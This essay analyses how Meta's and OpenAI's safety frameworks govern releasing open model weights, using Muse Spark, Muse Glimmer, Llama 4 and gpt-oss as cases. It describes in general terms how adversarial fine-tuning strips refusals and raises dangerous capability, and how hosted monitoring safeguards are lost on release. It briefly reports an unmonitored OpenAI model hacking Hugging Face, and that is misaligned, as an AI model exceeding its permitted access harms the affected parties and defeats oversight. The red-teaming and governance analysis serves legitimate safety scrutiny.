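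Results after fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks and evidence about what the model never learned would both be more informative than refusal rates. Meta's own training in those subjects should produce the fine-tuning results. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes training data filtering, safety training and product guardrails as successive layers of protection. Only data filtering has much chance of still working after the weights are released, and Meta's framework sets no criterion for it.

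### Which models count as "Frontier AI"

These rules apply only to what Meta calls Frontier AI. In the appendix to the first version, Meta limited this to models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, although in the introduction it wrote "match or exceed". Under the narrower definition, a company that trailed its rivals would have had no Frontier AI to assess, however dangerous its models were.

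The new definition covers new or substantially modified general-purpose models that meet any of these conditions:

- The model is reasonably likely to be more capable, in one of the risk areas, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards.
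- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.

The second condition is an improvement because once Meta has rated one model High, later models that equal it are covered even if the rest of the industry has moved on. Specialised models, such as tools for designing proteins, remain outside because they are not general-purpose, and so do smaller general models that are weaker than Meta's best. The computing condition covers few of these smaller models. At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took less than 10^25 operations, under a tenth of Meta's figure.

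Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. TechCentral.ie reported the remark in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* when Meta released that model in October 2026. If Meta continues this practice, its open models will often be weaker than its hosted ones, and some may fall outside the definition. Meta can still assess such models voluntarily. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card of a small open model, rates all three risk areas "moderate or lower", though two of the ratings are marked as inferred.

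### Early criticism and the second version

An early critic read the first version as a promise to keep the weights of dangerous models private and, if Meta offered the models through an API, to protect them reasonably well against jailbreaks. This was more a guess at Meta's intentions than a description of its rules. Meta counted use in its own products as a type of release, so "Do not release", taken literally, also ruled out hosting. The reading fits the second version better, because that version allows Meta to host a High model with safeguards. For open release, it assumes an attacker who retrains the model, which makes publishing the weights very hard to justify, though Meta has not written a rule against it.

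The same critic thought that Meta could always avoid the rule to stop development. A model was Critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could propose a narrower deployment. Meta has since removed the stop rule but kept that phrase for models that would uniquely enable a scenario. Such a model could be Critical if Meta plans to publish its weights and High if Meta plans to host it, because hosting offers ways to mitigate the risk that publication does not. This is defensible because the plan does change the risk, but a model rated "High" for hosting could still be Critical if Meta published it. Under a criterion Meta has added, a model is also Critical if further development itself could contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta cannot avoid that rating by changing the deployment.

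Meta made clearer changes after other complaints, though the complaints may not have prompted them. The critic found the cyber thresholds very high and the risk assessment short on detail. In 2025 the first cyber scenario required an automated break-in to a fully patched network with the best available security. It now covers networks with security typical of their class, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta has also added the figures for hacking and refusals. Another objection was that Meta measured uplift against existing AI models. Meta has changed part of that baseline, its "net new" criterion, to exclude general-purpose AI.

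### The first and second test cases under Meta's rules

The first test case is a model that is over the biological threshold but safe enough to host. The second version of Meta's framework would rate it High. It would still allow hosting, because the safeguards reduce the risk from 10 to 1. For an open release, Meta would have to assume that an attacker retrains the model, and could count only the safeguards that remain in the weights. Meta may proceed only with safeguards it has "defined, implemented and validated", so a lack of evidence that protection survives in the weights would block the release. The refusal criterion is the weak point, since a team that tested only jailbreaks could claim to have met it.

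The first version would probably have stopped this release too, but its text supports that decision less clearly. In that version, Meta promised to consider how others might enhance a model. It mentioned tools and scaffolding but not an attacker who continues the training, so a team could have argued that good refusals had lowered the model's risk level to moderate.

The second test case, a model just under the threshold that fine-tuning would push over it, shows the value of the new tests. Meta would train the model in biology before release and, if it did this as well as an outsider could, would find a risk of 2.25 instead of 1.5. The model would then be High for release and "moderate or lower" for ordinary hosting. Meta could host it but could not publish it without safeguards that survive retraining. If Meta put little effort into its own training, the measured risk might stay below 2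 and Meta would release the model.

All this assumes that the model counts as Frontier AI. Suppose Meta already hosts the model from the first test case, with its inherent risk of 10, and has rated no weaker model High. A new model with a risk of 1.5 is less capable than Meta's existing model and less advanced than any model it has rated High. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations and the new model does not surpass the leading models in another risk area, it meets none of the conditions for Frontier AI. Meta could publish it under the framework without the fine-tuning test that would have revealed the problem.

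## What Meta did with Llama 4, Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that fits this gap in its framework almost exactly. The release was Meta's second reversal of its policy on weights in sixteen months. The company had offered Llama 4 for download in April 2025 but kept Muse Spark on its own servers in April 2026.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, two months after it published the first version of its framework. In their model card, Meta described expert-designed tests of whether the models could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. For hacking, it identified the abilities an attacker would need, tested the models for them, and concluded that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophe. It does not seem to have assigned the models to any of the framework's three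 risk levels, or to have reported how they performed after fine-tuning in these areas. Outsiders therefore could not judge how close the models came to a threshold, or whether fine-tuning would take them over it.

The first version of Meta's framework allowed it to release a model only at the moderate level, so Meta presumably judged Llama 4 to be moderate. It may also have thought the framework did not apply. Under the narrower of the framework's two definitions, Frontier AI had to surpass the most advanced models, and Llama 4 fell far short of them. The Llama 4 models Maverick and Scout scored 18 and 13 at launch on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* gives Muse Spark's score a year later as 52. Llama 4's weakness is a fair reason to think the release did little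 harm, but Meta could have given a better one by publishing the test results.

Meta later admitted that some of Llama 4's benchmark scores came from unreleased versions fine-tuned for particular tasks (Fortune, 2026). The version that people could download did worse. The episode shows how far tuning can raise a model's score, and so how much a safety test of the unmodified model may miss.

### Muse Spark's High rating

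Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg began to qualify his support for open models in July 2025. In a post on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, one day after the second version of the framework. People could use it in the Meta AI app and on the web, and Meta gave selected customers a private preview of an API.

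Meta published its safety report on Muse Spark on 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model High for chemical and biological risk as a precaution, because it had not shown that the model would help an attacker but could not rule it out. Besides testing scientific knowledge, Meta tested the model on "bottlenecks", the obstacles that would otherwise stop or slow an attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on bottlenecks for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for operational execution. The best of three open models tested alongside it, which Meta's summary does not name, scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. Some of this help was evidently already available for download, though Meta reported Muse Spark's results without further training in the dangerous subjects.

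Three kinds of safeguard brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" in Meta's judgement:

- refusals on dangerous and dual-use topics
- systems that detect and deter persistent misuse
- monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods for signs of a serious attacker

Of the safeguards, only the refusals would have been released with the weights. Meta measured those refusals on the deployed system, not the bare model, so the score of 98.0 on BioTIER, the refusal test described in the previous section, does not show how often a downloaded copy would refuse, even before anyone retrained it.

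Other parts of the assessment also rely on hosting. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. When tested as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task, Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful requests in the AgentHarm benchmark, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of its agent results as a baseline for future products because attackers could not yet connect their own tools to the model in Meta AI, though they could if they had the weights.

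The cyber rating of "moderate or lower" would hold up better if the weights were published, since Meta based it mainly on what the model could not do. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Opus 4.6. It failed all ten attack scenarios in another benchmark, CyScenarioBench. Meta also cited refusals and misuse monitoring in support of the rating.

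Meta therefore had a good safety reason to keep the weights private. The second version of its framework allows deployment of a High model only with working safeguards, and two of the three kinds that Meta relied on work only if the model is hosted. Meta does not seem to have given this reason. In its summary of the launch decision, it explained why Muse Spark was safe enough for Meta AI and did not discuss publishing the weights. The framework did not require it to, because a preparedness report has to justify a deployment, not a decision to withhold weights.

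On launch day, Meta's leaders spoke as if the move to closed weights were temporary. Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Alexandr Wang said the company planned to open future versions.

### Muse Glimmer and the edge of the framework

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training the small model to imitate the large one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the release on 10 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially.

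In the model card, Meta states that Muse Glimmer is not Frontier AI under its framework because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's promise to publish a preparedness report for each Frontier AI release therefore did not cover Muse Glimmer, and Meta appears not to have published one. Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and put the results in the card, referring readers to the Muse Spark report for the methods. It had written a separate evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, a later hosted version of Muse Spark.

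Meta ran chemical and biological tests on Muse Glimmer. The scores below, in per cent, come from the model card and the Muse Spark report. For comparison, Meta included Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | Muse Spark (hosted in April) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, molecular biology | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
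| VCT, virology | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, dual-use biology | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| WMDP-Chem, dual-use chemistry | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA, laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Muse Glimmer scores below Kimi K3 on all six tests and does about as well as other open models of its size. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to "materially enable new threats upon release", and its bottleneck tests also gave a rating of "moderate or lower".

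Meta did not test Muse Glimmer for cyber risk or loss of control. It inferred "moderate or lower" for both because Muse Spark had that rating and Muse Glimmer is weaker. The inference is sound as far as ability goes, but it applies a hosted model's rating to a published one, and Meta's own rules rate the two separately. Comparing the unmodified models also does not show what Muse Glimmer can do after someone has trained it to hack.

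The card includes no results from a version that Meta fine-tuned to be more dangerous. The only safety-related training Meta describes made the model safer. Meta trained the model on curated examples of good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to reward helpful answers and penalise rule-breaking. Meta lists fine-tuning, which can undo such training, among the intended uses of the full-precision weights.

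The missing test would have taken little compute. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two chips to attack a model of 6.9 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to size, the same attack on Muse Glimmer would take about three days. The test would probably have found nothing alarming, since anyone who wants help with a biological weapon would do better to start from Kimi K3. But Meta already had a High rating for the model it distilled Muse Glimmer from, and the two models score only two points apart on WMDP-Bio. A framework that required the test for every open release, however the model compared with Meta's best, would have placed little burden on Meta here.

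### Opening Muse Spark itself

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much harder case. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) traces the model to Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released as a hosted model in August. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token.

A later version of a model that Meta had rated High almost certainly counts as Frontier AI under the second version of the framework, unless Meta had removed some of its abilities. Meta would then have to run the fine-tuning tests it requires before an open release. The decision closely resembles the first test case, in which hosted safeguards had made a model acceptable. It also partly resembles the third, because Kimi K3 was already available and did better than the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests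 above.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and concluded that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement does not name a risk level or mention a fine-tuning test. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

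Extra safety training is a weak substitute for detection and monitoring because fine-tuning can remove it. Meta may have had stronger grounds, such as a fine-tuning test showing that the retrained model stays below High, or a judgment that the model no longer contributes substantially now that others offer similar help. Each is a different reading of the framework, and the announcement is consistent with all of them. The delay in the full report also matters more than it did in April, because Meta cannot withdraw these weights if the report reveals a problem.

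The rules may have changed. This announcement and Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), from the same month, cite a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This could be a new name for the second version, since Meta still uses that version's risk levels for Muse Wonder, or a new text with different conditions for release.

Muse Spark Open also weakens one practical barrier to misuse, the computing power that the largest models need. Meta demonstrated the model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, though fine-tuning a model of this size still takes far more equipment.

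The Muse Model License sets conditions that no safeguard enforces. Riley reports that the license prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products built on the model to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. These terms constrain businesses that Meta could sue, but they will do little to deter criminals.

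### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Zuckerberg defended open models on political grounds in a 14-page essay published with Muse Glimmer. He found it "inherently problematic" to hold that the only safe path was an extreme concentration of power, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. He also wanted American open models to overtake Chinese ones, and asked the US government to remove restrictions on training data that put American models at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) described the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign. The case for openness gained some support after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

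Commentators give commercial reasons for Meta's changes of course. The Decoder suggested that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it has to start recouping its enormous spending on AI. Four months before the launch, Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that Zuckerberg was turning towards models that Meta could sell and that Wang favoured closed release. It also reported that managers had told some staff to stop talking publicly about open source while the company reconsidered its investment after Llama 4. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* linked the return to open weights to the rising costs of running AI and to businesses' desire to control their models.

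Only the Bloomberg report cites inside sources, and they are anonymous. The rest is inference, though the timing supports it. In April 2026 both safety and commercial interests favoured keeping Muse Spark closed, so that decision doesn't show which mattered more. By October Meta was willing to release the weights of a successor, although doing so would still remove the monitoring that its April assessment had relied on. Days earlier it had started selling access to Muse Wonder, its most capable model to date, through its API while keeping the weights private. The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects Meta's commercial interest in hosting, since the companies that need a separate agreement are those that could compete with it at scale. Safety could still explain the change if Meta spent the intervening months building protections that survive retraining, and the full evaluation report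 should show whether it did.

Zuckerberg has not published a rule for which models will stay open. In August he said that bigger open models were coming soon, and Meta announced that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. By the time Meta released them, Muse Wonder had surpassed it. This is consistent with Wang's remark that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, but the fact that Meta has a more advanced model does not show how dangerous the released one may be.

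Zuckerberg did promise to give independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, which management controls under the second version of the framework. The directors would approve the criteria and not necessarily each release, so their influence will depend on how specific the criteria are. If they approved a requirement to publish fine-tuning results before the weights, Meta could no longer release a model first and explain afterwards. Outside pressure is unlikely to lead to such a requirement soon, since the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests.

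## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of weights

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its second, is dated 15 April 2025. It mentions weights three times, each time in discussing release. OpenAI does not state in it that it will never publish the weights of a dangerous model, so any such prohibition has to follow from the general deployment rules.

### When a release needs a fresh assessment

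OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risks. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. A separate Capabilities Report records the model's test results.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model, and it lists "releasing weights" as an example. Approval to put a model in ChatGPT is therefore not approval to offer it for download. The framework covers a change only if it makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", but releasing weights almost always will, because a report that relies on monitoring and account bans cannot apply when people run the model on their own computers.

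A model below the thresholds may have no Safeguards Report, so the question is whether its Capabilities Report still holds once the weights are released. OpenAI wants its tests to reflect the access that attackers will have, and its example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". This rule adds testing only for models whose weights will be published. Like Meta's rule, it makes the test harder without changing the threshold. It appears only as an example in brackets after the word "should". OpenAI doesn't say whether it means fine-tuning to remove refusals or to train the model in the dangerous subject. The second is likelier, since OpenAI already tests every covered model in a version that hardly ever refuses.

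Meta could leave Muse Glimmer outside its framework because the model was weaker than Muse Spark. OpenAI's framework applies to models that might reach a fixed threshold, so it can cover a small open model however much weaker that model is than the company's best. Under a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one that did not cross the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This exemption does not cover a model distilled from a High one, as Muse Glimmer was from Muse Spark. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

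### What High and Critical require

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas, called Tracked Categories. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

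| Category | A model is High if it can | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
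| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This commitment applies regardless of deployment plans, so the halt should come long before anyone proposes to release the model's weights.

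The 2025 framework contains no standard for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update it before it had such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had Critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and strengthened the protection and encryption of weights. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 framework. The public therefore could not have learned from the framework beforehand what standard OpenAI would apply to Astra.

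### The argument against releasing a High model

The argument that OpenAI cannot publish a High model runs as follows.

1. Publishing weights is an external deployment that the framework covers.
2. Before it deploys a High model externally, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm from misuse.
3. OpenAI must also apply security controls that strictly limit access to a High model.
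4. Publishing the weights gives everyone access and removes most of the safeguards against misuse.
5. Publishing a High model therefore breaks both requirements.

The text supports the claims about coverage and misuse safeguards almost word for word, but its support for the claim about security is weaker. OpenAI writes that access "must be strictly limited", but the sentence begins "For all models, especially those presenting High capabilities". If that sentence ruled out publishing weights, it would do so even for a harmless model, yet OpenAI released gpt-oss under this version of the framework. The passage is about who can access OpenAI's systems, and the appendix on security never mentions weights. Elsewhere, OpenAI ties security controls to model development and misuse safeguards to deployment. On that reading, OpenAI may publish the weights but must protect them from theft until it does.

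The purpose of the controls favours the stricter reading, since it makes little sense to guard weights because they could help a terrorist and then publish them. But that is an inference about what OpenAI wants, and a company that wished to release a High model could argue that the wording allows it.

The argument from misuse is much stronger. OpenAI recognises three kinds of claim about misuse safeguards:

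- robustness, meaning that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model
- usage monitoring, which catches them before they do too much harm
- trust-based access, under which only people unlikely to cause such harm get the model

OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim of robustness, monitoring or trust-based access. Releasing the weights rules out monitoring and trust-based access, but a model with High capability could in principle still meet the requirement through robustness alone. OpenAI's examples of robustness measures include unlearning and filtering the training data, neither of which requires hosting the model.

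In practice this route is rarely available. Before a release, OpenAI should measure the model's ability after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model still reaches High, the protection in the weights has failed, and if it stays below High, the model does not need misuse safeguards. The exception would be a model that OpenAI's researchers can fine-tune to High but outside attackers cannot. That is hard to rely on, since one skilled outside team would be enough to defeat the protection.

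The framework strongly implies a ban on releasing the weights of models that are High in biology or hacking, but OpenAI never states one. The case against releasing a model that is High in AI self-improvement is weak, because OpenAI lists only security controls at that level and the case therefore depends almost entirely on the weaker point about access. OpenAI also commits to minimising the associated risk before deploying any High model, but it gives little idea of what that would involve for a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research.

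OpenAI mentions weights a third time in its list of measures that could support trust-based access. The list includes access conditions that vary between users, such as rate limits, fine-tuning access and "releasing weights". OpenAI seems to have in mind giving the weights to some trusted parties but not others, perhaps to a government laboratory that must run the model on its own machines. This is much more limited than publishing the weights, but it is another sign that OpenAI did not intend its security controls to keep High weights inside the company in every case.

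### Who can approve a release

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest additional ones or different deployment conditions. If the proposal is to release the weights of a High model, the obvious alternative is to host it. OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", so the group has considerable discretion. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and under certain conditions OpenAI may adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system.

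The group only advises OpenAI Leadership, which makes the final decision. Leadership here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. It appoints the group's members and chair, can accept residual risk, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it if necessary.

This last check suits a hosted product. For weights, it works only before the upload, and OpenAI does not require the board's approval beforehand. OpenAI's promise to review safeguards when evidence shows they are failing has the same limitation, as does its plan to reassess its tests as techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improve. OpenAI regards any single test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. That is a good reason to leave a wide margin before a release, but OpenAI doesn't specify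 how wide.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

It is also unclear how far OpenAI has changed the staff behind these assessments. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

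### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to meet legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It supplements the Preparedness Framework, which, according to OpenAI (2026), "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate rule for open weights. OpenAI commits to considering "the model's release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, and to withholding a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework treats releasing weights as ordinary deployment with fewer safeguards. It sorts models into three tiers, and for biology and hacking the upper two largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

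It defines the relevant harms much more broadly, though, and includes a material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has not lowered the upper tiers to match, so the broader definition probably does not make release any harder. Its coverage is narrower in one respect, because the legal definitions depend on how much computing went into training. A small open-weight model could fall outside this document while the Preparedness Framework still applied to it.

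In describing its security measures, OpenAI promises encryption, monitoring and access controls for "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" supports the looser reading of the security requirement, under which the duty to guard weights ends when OpenAI releases them. OpenAI may have used the word only because published weights need no guarding, but it could easily have added that it will not publish models above a certain tier.

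The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI does not track under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, where OpenAI can look for coordinated accounts. But OpenAI cannot monitor use this way once it publishes a model's weights, so skipping the tests as well would leave few safeguards.

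### The rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of the company's main security document. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the aim is to connect safeguards for monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment, with outside organisations involved. OpenAI does not mention publishing weights.

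The plan deals mostly with dangers that arise while a model is still on OpenAI's computers. Its new monitoring, for example, inspects a model's internal activity at every token and uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. Few people who download a model would pay for that much extra computing, and an attacker certainly would not. The more OpenAI's case for safety depends on such measures, the less of it will apply to an open release, so a revised framework would need an explicit rule on weights more than the current one does.

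No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the second version's combination of automated tests and expert assessment. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to deployment without announcing a replacement. At the end of the month, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, called for industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* presents this as a proposal for shared standards, which is different from a revised company policy.

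### The first and second test cases under OpenAI's rules

In the first test case, OpenAI hosts a High model with a residual risk of 1 and wants to publish its weights. The Safeguards Report for hosting would not cover the release. A new report could count only the protection that survives in the weights, and the fine-tuned model has a risk of 15, above the limit of 2. The Safety Advisory Group should reject the plan and recommend continued hosting. Leadership could overrule the group, but that would break OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a High model before sufficiently minimising the risk.

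A careless assessment is the more likely way for this release to be approved. OpenAI's examples of evidence for robustness are attacks by testers, counts of known jailbreaks, and results from jailbreak benchmarks and prize competitions. None of these involves retraining the model, whereas Meta explicitly assumes an attacker who does so. OpenAI must address every plausible known route to harm, which should lead it to the same assumption, but a team in a hurry could reuse the jailbreak results from the hosted version.

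The result for the second test case, the model just under the threshold, depends on the words in brackets about fine-tuning. If OpenAI follows its own example, it will find a risk of 2.25, classify the model as High for release and keep it hosted. If its fine-tuning is weaker than an outsider's and brings the risk only to 1.9, the model stays under the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, and it would be reasonable to do so again with a result this close to the limit.

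The footnote on derived models could be misread when OpenAI wants to publish a compressed copy of a hosted model it has already judged to be below High. A team could cite the footnote to skip further work, even though OpenAI separately lists releasing weights as a reason for a fresh assessment. The footnote contains no warning against this reading. For gpt-oss, OpenAI did run the fine-tuning test before it published the weights.

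## OpenAI's fine-tuning test before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, about three weeks late. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Sam Altman had postponed the launch in July to give the team more time for safety tests, especially of "high-risk areas", as The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon and launch a browser* (2025) reported. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that the model "can't be deprecated".

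The gpt-oss release is a real example of the second test case, the model just under the threshold. OpenAI's tests put the unmodified gpt-oss-120b below High in all three Tracked Categories, so OpenAI could have hosted it without the safeguards that a High model needs. The remaining question was whether outsiders could raise its capabilities to High once they had the weights.

### Two additional questions

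Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated harm by measuring how often the published model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker would not use the model as published. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

OpenAI added two questions to its usual assessment:

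- Could an adversary fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

The Preparedness Framework calls for an answer only to the first question. It allows the release of a model that stays below High after fine-tuning, even if it is the best open model for biology. The second question therefore made the assessment stricter. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight to what the model adds to existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little about an open model after release.

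OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after strong fine-tuning. On the second question, OpenAI found that a significant advance was unlikely. OpenAI does not claim that the study settles the model's overall risk level, and writes only that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

### How the researchers attacked their own model

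The imagined attacker has technical skill, good tools for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train gpt-oss further. The researchers used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. They tested a near-final version of the larger model but not gpt-oss-20b, which was reasonable because the smaller model is weaker.

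In one kind of training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a general science benchmark stayed about the same. In a second kind, they tried to improve its ability in one dangerous subject. For biology, the model learned to search the web better while reasoning and practised on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers published only a general account of this training and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

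OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its own model that customers could use only through the company, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers that it did not fine-tune: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get out of the hosted model with jailbreaks.

### Biology: strong on knowledge, weak on laboratory mistakes

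The four main biology tests cover different obstacles to making a biological weapon. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves and serve as proxies. The human baselines come from scientists with doctorates, though OpenAI calculated them differently from test to test.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the three open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
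| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge, the kind that specialists seldom write down | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, mistakes in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

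The published model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither should need a budget close to seven figures, so attackers with far fewer resources could probably have obtained most of the gain. Even with the extra training, the model scored below the experts on the two tests of laboratory mistakes.

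SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more automated tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on them as o3 and some three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The claim in the study's abstract that the model "underperforms" o3 fits OpenAI's internal tests better than it fits these four. SecureBio also ran longer tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that, over the whole assessment, gpt-oss stayed below o3 in reliability and depth.

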